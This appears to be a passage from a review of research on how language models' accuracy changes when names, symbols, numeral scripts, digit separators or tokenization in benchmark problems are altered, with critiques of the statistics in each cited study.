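The "problem only" column is the closest thing to a repeat control for renaming. About a quarter of the failures disappeared when the model tried again. The names did not necessarily cause the rest, because the original success may have been luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will occasionally solve the original, then fail the renamed version twice. The researchers would have had to rerun the originals too to detect this.

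The expert's opening rescued more renaming failures than kernel failures. With renaming, the model succeeded only with the opening in 90 cases and only without it in 28. For kernel rewrites the numbers were 15 and 6, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.078). Hao and colleagues therefore say that an expert's opening rescues renaming failures but not kernel failures. But the ratios are not very different, at 3.2 to 1 and 2.5 to 1, and there were far fewer kernel cases, so the experiment does not show that the opening fails to help with kernel rewrites.

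If a model solves a renamed problem only after seeing the opening of an expert's solution, that doesn't show that the names caused its earlier failure. The opening often supplies an idea, such as the general form of the answer, that would make the problem easier under any names. Openings helped models recover from the most failures when the new names were descriptive, even though such names barely lower accuracy. Giving the same openings to models that had failed the original problems would be a useful comparison.

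### When the variable is called "a"

In one problem from 1989, the variable "a" was renamed "coefalpha". When the software made this change in the openings of the models' own solutions, it also replaced the article "a", so "a randomly chosen point" became "coefalpha randomly chosen point". The models often restored the article and the original variable names as they continued.

Hao and colleagues say that their renamed problems are equivalent to the originals because only the names change. That is true only if the software distinguishes a variable from a word with the same spelling. Their collision check covers the new name but not other uses of the old one. The case they report comes from the experiment with openings, but they also made the benchmark's variants by text substitution. A reader can still work out what the damaged sentence means, so the answer is probably unchanged. But a model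 could fail such a problem because of the garbled English, and the same damage may partly explain why the models' own openings helped so little.

### Renaming in code

Renaming is easier to verify in code because researchers can run the program before and after. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict the output of short Python programs from the LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval benchmarks. The researchers replaced names with random strings, so that "sum" might become "uoWIfiQc". The table shows the percentage of programs whose output each of six models predicted correctly.

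| Model | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed | CRUXEval, original | CRUXEval, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 59.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 54.7 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 26.5 | 37.5 |

Eight of the nine models did better after renaming. The scoring may explain this, since random strings are unlikely to make code easier to follow. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two renamed versions of each program, and they seem to have counted a program as solved if the model was right about either. A model with a 50% chance on each attempt would then score 50% on the originals and 75% on programs with two renamed versions.

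Gemini 3 is the exception. It had solved every original LiveCodeBench program but failed almost a third of them after renaming, even though it may have had two attempts at each, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new names could be responsible, but so could something about the runs, such as answers that exceeded the five-minute limit. GPT-5.2 shows no similar drop.

The study's most prominent figure, a performance drop of up to 70%, comes from loop unrolling, not renaming. Unrolling writes out the last one or two passes through a loop separately. After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether that score was 24% or 100%. Such different models would be unlikely to lose nearly the same proportion. The pattern would make sense if the software could unroll a loop in only about 30% of the programs, but the researchers calculated scores out of all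 the programs.

### Misleading names in code

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on summarising code, completing it, searching for it and matching it to a description. The researchers replaced the names in the code with similar words, with placeholders such as "var0", or with names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative. When the names came from another program, the models' answers often moved toward what that program did. The direction of such errors can be more informative than their number. Chance would not push errors toward the meaning of the new names, so this is good evidence that the models were using the names.

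Relying on names is often sensible, since programmers choose them to explain what code does. Names had less influence in a further test, where Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable that could be determined from the surrounding code. Most of the models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are old by current standards.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of a more recent model, similarly found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code. A model could copy a wrong name and still reproduce the program's logic correctly, so this is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a wrong prediction of the output.

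### Coding agents on real repositories

Most professional programming involves whole repositories, not short functions. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) as agents that search a repository, edit its files and run tests. Each model had to fix 54 real software issues, using two sets of agent software.

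This study properly controls for variation between repeated runs by running the agent 20 times on each issue's original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The success rate dropped in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, significantly so in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. Even when agents succeeded, they often used more tokens on the rewritten code, which raised costs by up to 23%.

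Renaming local variables was one of 14 kinds of rewrite. Each version used three kinds chosen at random, so about four in five versions had no renaming at all. Other rewrites added code that did nothing, sometimes with words copied from the issue description. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for one of those words and was misled by the useless code. Mahmud and colleagues therefore show that strong agents are somewhat sensitive to how code is written, but not how much of that sensitivity is due to names.

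### New names and settings in school mathematics

Teachers often reuse a problem by changing its characters and setting. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) did this with 130 high-school-level problems. Two AI models wrote four new versions of each, with different people, objects, wording and variable names but the same numbers, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Of the 34 models tested, 28 did worse on the new versions.

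| Model | Original (%) | New versions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4 | 48.9 | −9.6 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |

With 130 originals, one problem is worth about 0.8 points, so a change of three points in a single model could easily be chance. The consistent direction across models is better evidence. But names, setting and wording all changed together, so a drop could come from any of them.

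A change of setting can also alter the problem by accident. In one original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives

(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x),

so x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The question concerns the ratio of her first editions to his signed copies, and Bob gives Alice y of his signed copies. A dog that changes walkers is still a dog, but a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition. On a literal reading, Alice still has 16 first editions after the gift, so the equation becomes

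(16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y),

which gives y = 8. The official answer is still 5. Kirtane and colleagues print this pair as their example of a successful rewrite, yet a model that read the new version literally would lose a mark for it.

### The effect of model strength

In school mathematics, the strongest models' scores barely changed after renaming, while some of the smallest models' scores fell by about ten points. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly every problem, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a weakness in them.

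On the much harder Putnam problems, which leave more room for errors, garbled names lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 5.4 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.8. But GPT-4o had solved so few problems that its drop was 28% of its original score, compared with 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By that measure the stronger model was much less sensitive, though still affected.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest model that Hao and colleagues tested, doesn't fit a simple trend of improvement. On a sample of 100 problems, garbled names lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 47.1%, counting only problems with a valid answer to both versions. The other three kinds of name lowered it by 3.5 to 8.1 points, none of them significant on its own. With so few problems and one run of each, the true effect of garbled names could be much smaller than 12 points.

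A change of prompt may recover some of the loss. When Hao and colleagues told o3 to change garbled names back into clear symbols before solving, its accuracy on 100 problems rose from 48% to 58%, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077). None of these studies measured the effect of renaming alone in the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

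## What happens when familiar symbols are replaced or given new meanings?

Renaming a variable leaves most of a problem's vocabulary alone. Researchers have also made two more drastic changes, which are easy to confuse. One replaces familiar words or symbols throughout a problem with unfamiliar ones. The other keeps the familiar symbols but changes the rule for reading them. An addition problem shows the difference, using the invented digits from the toy example of the three solvers:

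| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits, base ten | 27 + 62 | 89 |
| New digits, base ten | ○■ + □○ | ☆★ |
| Familiar digits, base nine | 27 + 62 | 100 |

Replacing the digits with new symbols changes how numbers look but not their values. In base nine, the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens, so 27 means 25 and 62 means 56. Their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base nine.

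Giving familiar symbols new meanings is a harder test than replacing them, because the new meanings conflict with habit. A solver who sees 27 + 62 under a new reading rule has to avoid the usual answer, 89, while ○■ + □○ has no usual answer. People have similar trouble in the Stroop test, where they are slow to name a word's ink colour if the word spells a different colour.

Failures under a new rule are also harder to interpret. A model that answers 89 when asked to add 27 + 62 in base nine may only be able to add in base ten. It may also be able to carry at nine but revert to base ten, or it may have missed the instruction. The problem has also changed, because the same digits now stand for different quantities. Rewriting the base-ten problem 27 + 62 in base nine without changing the quantities would give 30 + 68, with the answer 108.

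### Planning problems in disguise

*PlanBench* (2022), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tests whether language models can plan. In its best-known domain, Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time, and the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. The prompt includes the rules. For example, the hand must be empty to pick up a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

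Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but disguises the names, with either misleading words or random strings. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of names for the actions, including these two:

| Ordinary name | Misleading name | Random name |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | attack | tltezi |
| Put down | succumb | jchntg |
| Stack | overcome | deesdu |
| Unstack | feast | xavirm |

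Random strings only introduce new symbols, but misleading words also conflict with habit, because the solver must ignore what a word like "attack" usually means. A standard planning program doesn't use the meanings of names, so all three versions are the same problem for it. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), also from Kambhampati's group, one such program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 Mystery problems in about a quarter of a second each.

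Early language models failed nearly all of the disguised problems. When *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) asked GPT-3-era models for the shortest plan, the best result was 8 of 600 problems solved with misleading words and 4 with random strings. By 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without built-in written reasoning, solved 62.6% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but models of this kind still solved only a few percent of the disguised ones.

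OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with new random strings. The paper added the random strings because the misleading words were already public and might have been in the model's training data. But it also changed the prompt format, so the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% could have come from the strings themselves, the new format or the loss of words the model had seen in training.

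In *EvoPlan* (2026), by contrast, the variant with misleading words was the hardest for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and made its written reasoning longer. Qwen3-32B needed a larger reasoning budget to do well on this variant, whereas gpt-oss-120b did well with less. One would expect this if Qwen3-32B had to keep correcting for the words' usual meanings.

Newer models have largely caught up on the original benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised set about moving goods. Without help, the model averaged 97%, and its scores varied so little across sets that it must have scored roughly 95% or higher on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, and its scores varied much more.

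On harder planning tasks, a disguise still made a difference to recent models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used 360 tasks based on an international planning competition:

| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be chance. Even if the tasks GPT-5 solved in the two versions overlapped as little as possible, McNemar's test statistic would be 7.6, above the 3.84 needed for significance. GPT-5 still solved 152 disguised tasks, so most of its planning skill did not depend on familiar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added later, solved 245 of the ordinary tasks, more than any conventional planner in the comparison.

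Renaming symbols hides a familiar domain only if nothing else in the prompt identifies it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaced "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3" to remove clues to meaning. But in the prompt the paper prints, the file with the renamed symbols is still headed "Blocks planning domain" and names the domain "mystery-blocks". A model could use these labels to recognise the puzzle and translate the symbols back, so success would not show that it had worked from the rules alone.

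### Linguistics puzzles with scrambled spelling

Solving a Blocksworld problem doesn't depend on the names used, but in a puzzle about a real language, familiar words can reveal the answer. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some words or sentences in a language with their translations, and the solver is meant to infer the grammar and translate new examples. A model that already knows the language, such as Welsh, can translate them without inferring the grammar.

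To prevent this, the researchers removed the names of the languages and gave each problem up to six new spellings. They could not simply shuffle the letters, because some rules depend on how letters sound. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. It is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı.

The vowels in each pair belong together because speakers form them with similar lip and tongue positions. A new spelling can swap the whole pair e, i with the pair o, u and preserve the pattern. Splitting the pairs would make the connection between the last vowel and the suffix look arbitrary, and could make the puzzle much harder. Specialists therefore wrote separate rules for each problem. They also kept any borrowed words that would help a solver, and two medallists from the international olympiad checked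 a sample of the results.

The best models' scores fell from about 59% with the original spelling to 48% with the new ones. GPT-5 was the strongest on the scrambled versions. Khouja and colleagues also ran several controls, and these were the average scores:

| Control | Original spelling (%) | New spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the data needed to solve the problem | 8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning, five unpublished problems | 25 | 20 |
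| GPT-4o, the same five problems | 16 | 9 |
| People, six easy problems | 21.7 | 16.0 |

In the first control, GPT-4o could answer some original questions without any of the evidence in the puzzle. Memorised answers cannot explain the drops on the unpublished problems, which had not appeared online, but five problems is a very small sample.

In the human test, 172 adults each received one problem in either its original or a scrambled spelling. Scores were 5.7 points lower with the scrambled spelling, a difference on the edge of significance (p = 0.041 in one analysis and 0.059 in another). Khouja and colleagues report the models' average drop on the same six problems as 8.6 points in one place and 12.8 in another. They add that models with built-in written reasoning lost less than other models, and about as much as people did. New spelling may therefore make problems slightly harder for any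 solver, and this effect should be subtracted before the rest of a model's drop is counted as lost knowledge.

Much of the drop does seem to come from models no longer being able to use what they already know of a language. It was largest for widely spoken languages, at 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. A model that translates Italian from memory is using an unintended shortcut, which scrambling the Italian removes. If the model then fails, that is evidence that its original score overstated its ability to infer grammar, but not that it can infer grammar only in familiar spelling.

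Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by its worst result across all its versions, which lowered GPT-5's score to 29%. Chance would produce some of that decline, and they did not rerun identical questions to measure how much. To test whether awkward tokens hurt performance, they split the text into single characters for one multilingual model, Aya 23 35B. Its score did not improve, but it started at only 5%, so the test had little ability to detect a benefit.

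Khouja and colleagues tested no models from 2026, so 48% is no longer a good guide to what models can do. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, reports a test on the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which the organisers had kept secret. The official jury scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5, above the gold medal threshold of 70 and high enough for fourth place among 255 contestants. The problems had their normal spelling, but the languages were very rare, and the researchers' analysis suggests that what little the models knew of them does not explain the results. So at least one model can infer an unfamiliar grammar well. A new run of LingOly-TOO would be needed to measure how much scrambled spelling still lowers such a model's score.

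### Arithmetic in base nine and other changed conventions

The best-known tests of changed reading rules come from Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They took tasks that models did well and changed an assumption that people normally leave unstated, such as that numbers are in base ten. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) expresses the design as a function,

f_w(x) = y,

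where x is the input, w is the set of assumptions about the world and y is the answer. If x is "27 + 62", then y is 89 when w includes base ten and 100 when it includes base nine. Wu and colleagues called the versions with unusual assumptions counterfactual tasks. They made 11 of them and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of the time.

Their main control was a comprehension check, an easier question about the new convention. For base nine, one could ask which number comes after 18. A model that answers 20 has understood that there is no digit 9. If it then gets 27 + 62 wrong, it probably didn't just overlook the instruction.

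The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual tasks, with or without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 usually passed the checks. Most scores were still better than guessing, so the models had some ability to work under the new rules. Wu and colleagues concluded that this ability was limited and that much of the models' success came from procedures tied to the usual conventions.

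The check makes a misread instruction less likely, but the model may still slip into base ten partway through a sum, and base-nine addition is still less practised than base-ten addition. Wrong answers can help show what happened. A model that answers 89 has added in base ten, while one that answers 90 may have carried correctly from the right-hand column but failed to carry from the next. Both count as failures, but only the first looks like a complete return to the old rule.

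These results describe models that are now more than three years old. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested another kind of changed convention, unfamiliar programming languages. It gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any unfamiliar language was 9 problems (11.2%), in Befunge-98.

The perfect scores in Python and JavaScript show that the models could solve these problems in familiar languages. But Befunge differs from Python in more than its symbols. Each instruction is a single character on a two-dimensional grid, and the program can run left, right, up or down, so a programmer has to devise a new way to carry out the same computation. The result is therefore strong evidence that programming skill doesn't transfer freely to rare languages, but weak evidence about sensitivity to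 symbols.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 and 57 university students on letter puzzles in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training for the task.

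Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that this method could not establish such a general ability. They shuffled the alphabet or used larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a more systematic test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and always printed the new alphabet in the prompt. For example, if *b* and *u* trade places, *a u c d* should change to *a u c e*.

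Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 solved 48.8% and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on more complicated puzzles because people and models both did badly. With one added complication, such as a reversed string, people solved 35.8% and GPT-3 solved 33.3%.

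Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly which letter came before or after a given letter in the new alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and for letters that had moved it named the previous one correctly 97% of the time, so it could evidently read the new alphabets.

In a second experiment, Lewis and Mitchell used puzzles in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed the scores of GPT-4 (81.0% to 79.2%) or people (71.5% to 70.4%). The experiment left out grids that depend on numerical order, so the solver only had to tell the symbols apart. This suggests that the difficulty in the alphabet puzzles may have come from having to look up an unfamiliar order rather than from the new symbols alone.

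Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the real obstacle was counting. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models are bad at counting items in a list. They gave GPT-4 a tool for running code, which it used to find the positions without any instruction to do so. These are its correct answers, out of 10 for each kind of puzzle:

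| Kind of puzzle | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

Overall, GPT-4 with code performed about as well as people and significantly better than it did without code. A different shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same result, so GPT-4 had not just memorised the published puzzles. The nine failures in the top row also support the counting explanation, because in each one GPT-4 did not use code to measure the step and wrongly assumed it was one letter. It did use code in the one case it got right.

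But GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer when it couldn't use code, whereas with code it could also write out its reasoning, which might have helped even if it had never run a program. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4 could often find the rule when it had a way to work through the puzzle, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from counting.

Lewis and Mitchell also deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver can find the letter after *b* by locating *b* in the printed alphabet and reading the next letter, which GPT-4 could do. But their check tested only one such step at a time. An analogy requires several, and the solver first has to work out which relation to look for. GPT-4 could have been capable of each step and still failed to combine them in a direct answer.

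The two results are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models' direct answers were much less robust than people's, and Webb and colleagues showed that these failures did not come from a complete inability to find the rule. Whether GPT-4 "had" the skill depends partly on whether looking up an unfamiliar order counts as part of the skill or as a separate demand of the test.

Some puzzles also have two defensible answers, which complicates scoring. For example, changing *x k l y w* to *x y l k w* puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. For *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h*, while swapping gives *h a q r j*. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule such as swapping, including all ten errors in correcting a wrong letter with steps of two.

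In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five recent models on Webb and colleagues' puzzles, with 600 for each step size:

| Model | Steps of one letter (%) | Steps of two letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
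| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models did better than the people in Webb and colleagues' earlier study, who averaged 51.5% with steps of two. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-letter puzzles even at its lowest reasoning effort. Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code.

The weaker models' scores may understate their reasoning. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B fixed the incorrect letter in only 3% of puzzles and GLM-5.3 in 7%. This was also GPT-4's worst category. Long and colleagues accepted only the official answer, so some of the answers marked wrong could again be valid alternatives.

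GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores show that the strongest models can now solve puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. It is less clear how GPT-5.4 solves them, because Long and colleagues used a single alphabet that had been public since 2023. A freshly shuffled alphabet, like the one Webb and colleagues used as a control for GPT-4, would test whether exposure to the public one helped.

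## Does it matter how numbers are written and how text is cut into tokens?

The digits of real scripts have fixed values, unlike invented digits such as ◆. Hindi speakers can write 47 + 38 = 85 as ४७ + ३८ = ८५. Researchers can test separately whether a model correctly matches these digits to their values, which makes it easier to tell whether a wrong sum comes from misread digits.

### Arithmetic in twenty other scripts

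Reddy and colleagues, who estimated how common each set of numerals is, also tested whether models can calculate with them. They wrote 336 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions with numbers of up to eight digits, then rewrote the numbers in 20 other scripts. The rest of each question stayed in English, with words such as "plus" for the operations. Average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87%, depending on the model.

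The four large models in the study could read most of the numerals. In two easier tests, they named the script of an expression and converted single numbers into ordinary digits:

| Model | Named the script (%) | Converted the number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 | 77 |

All four models converted every number correctly in ten scripts, including Devanagari, Tamil and Thai. Several models, however, mistook the Somali script Osmanya for the Native American script Osage. Llama 3.3 recognised Burmese numerals every time but never converted them correctly.

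Conversion and arithmetic accuracy differ most for Balinese and N'Ko, a West African script. Each model correctly converted at least 97% of the numbers in these scripts, yet accuracy on sums was often zero. Misreading individual numbers can't explain those failures. But the arithmetic test also required the answer in the same script, while the conversion test only required converting other scripts into ordinary digits. A model could have read the numbers and found the right sum, then failed to write it in the original script.

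The Chinese questions used number words instead of digits, so they should be left out of any conclusion about the shapes of digits. For example, 3,826,995 became 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, or "three hundred eighty-two ten-thousands, six thousand nine hundred ninety-five". To calculate with that, a solver has to work out place values as well as recognise new symbols.

### The effect of the prompt

Telling the models the script's name made no noticeable difference. Translating only the operation word, such as using the Hindi word for "plus" with Devanagari digits, helped substantially. Writing the whole prompt in the matching language also helped, and adding a key that paired each digit with its ordinary equivalent helped most.

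Reddy and colleagues estimated the size of these effects with a mixed-effects logistic model, like the one used earlier for rewritten word problems. They left out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five scripts because accuracy was too low. These are some of the results:

| Change | Coefficient | Odds of a right answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari instead of ordinary digits | −1.995 | 0.14 |
| Tamil instead of ordinary digits | −3.406 | 0.03 |
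| One more token per digit | −0.198 | 0.82 |
| Operation word in the matching language | 0.369 | 1.45 |
| Whole prompt in the matching language | 0.238 | 1.27 |
| Whole prompt in the matching language, with a key | 0.581 | 1.79 |

If a model solves 80% of the problems in ordinary digits, these figures predict that it will solve 35% in Devanagari, or 49% with a translated prompt and a key. By this estimate, 31 points of the 45-point gap remain, although Reddy and colleagues say that prompts can greatly narrow it. But the formula uses the same coefficient for each kind of prompt in every script, so it could understate the benefit in some scripts and overstate it in others.

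Extra tokens have a much smaller effect. One more token per digit would lower the same model's accuracy from 80% to about 77%. Long token sequences may therefore contribute to the difficulty of rare scripts, but they don't account for most of it.

A key contains no information about how to add or divide, so if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model could already do the calculation and had trouble with the digits. The benefit of a Hindi word for "plus" supports the same conclusion, since the word leaves the numbers unchanged. The word may help the model recognise which script to read or write.

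### Could the scoring explain Gemini's results?

Reddy and colleagues told the models to respond only with the answer and did not test step-by-step reasoning, because they wanted to measure the effect of notation without extra help. The answer-only instruction prevented the models from visibly converting the problem into ordinary digits, solving it and converting the answer back. The paper doesn't give a setting for any private reasoning before the answer.

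The scoring also required each answer to match the expected one exactly, in the same script, so the right number in ordinary digits counted as wrong. That could have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, which were the lowest, but the study doesn't break down the errors in other scripts by type.

A second experiment, which used ordinary digits with different separators, gives a partial answer. When the models had to copy the separators in the question, many of Gemini's errors were in formatting. Showing it two worked examples eliminated almost all of these, and most of the remaining errors were in the arithmetic. Gemini also did badly when the researchers accepted any number format, so strict formatting rules don't fully explain its errors.

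Reddy and colleagues suggest that tokenization may have contributed to Gemini's low scores, because Gemini uses a separate token for every digit, while the other large models use tokens of up to three digits. But Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, also uses single-digit tokens, and its best results in the separator experiment were comparable to those of large models. Single-digit tokens alone therefore don't explain Gemini's scores.

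### Commas, periods and spaces

The separator experiment used six conventions. For example, the number written 922,436.38 in American notation is written 922.436,38 in much of Europe and 9,22,436.38 in India. When models could answer in any format, including a familiar one, most did nearly as well with separators as without them. Under that condition, separators had a much smaller effect than scripts.

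Requiring the answer to copy the question's format multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.45. Adding two worked examples more than made up for this, raising the odds to 5.4 times what they were when any format was accepted. Both figures are averages over the six conventions.

Models did worst when the comma and period traded places, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.10 compared with American notation. This swap gives familiar symbols new meanings, as base nine does. An American reader would read 4.359 as a little over four, while a German reader could read it as more than four thousand. A thin space between groups of digits creates no such conflict, and when used with a period as the decimal point, it had the smallest effect of the five unfamiliar conventions.

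Mixing notations can also cause errors, even when all the symbols are familiar. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that state-of-the-art models make mistakes when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger.

### How groups of digits fall out of line

Many models cut a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. People usually put commas in from the right. The difference matters in addition, as this problem shows:

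8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395

Grouping from the right keeps the same place values in each column:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

The last groups add to 1,395, so the solver writes 395 and carries 1. The next groups and the carried 1 add to 358. Then 492 + 877 is 1,369, which gives 369 and another carry, and 8 + 4 + 1 is 13. Each group in the answer depends only on the two groups above it and any carry.

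Grouping from the left breaks this pattern, because the answer has eleven digits and the numbers being added have only ten:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The first groups add to 1,336, but the answer's first token holds only 133, so the remaining 6 begins the next token. That token's other digits, 93, come from the second groups, which add to 935 with a carry. The next token, 583, combines the 5 from 935 with 83 from the sum of the third groups. Every token after the first combines parts of two sums.

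Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that digit grouping can greatly affect how accurately models add. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 normally grouped digits into tokens from the left, but inserting commas made them group from the right. On 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Commas might have helped because they are familiar, or because they gave the models more tokens and therefore more computation. Singh and Strouse tested both possibilities on GPT-3.5 and found that the position of the digit groups mattered instead. Dollar signs, hash signs and other separators worked about as well as commas when they marked the same groups. Separators that marked groups from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

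In a larger experiment with 1,300 addition problems, GPT-3.5 with digits grouped from the left solved 94% of the problems in which the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% of those with a longer answer. With digits grouped from the right, it solved 98% of all the problems, so the extra carry does not explain its failures on longer answers.

In the problems with longer answers, GPT-3.5 almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the leftover 6.

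The two numbers being added can also be misaligned with each other, since grouping digits from the left splits a seven-digit number and a nine-digit number at different place values. GPT-3.5 still solved at least 90% of these problems when the answer was no longer than the longer number. So the main difficulty was an answer misaligned with both numbers, rather than misalignment in general.

GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. Singh and Strouse showed it examples that first repeated the numbers with commas and then gave the answer. Its accuracy rose almost to the level it reached when the question already had commas. Examples in which only the answer had commas helped much less. GPT-3.5 could therefore convert the numbers to the better format and add them, but it did not do the conversion without writing it out.

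### Additions of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on much longer sums. They gave each model 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model that had no tool for running code.

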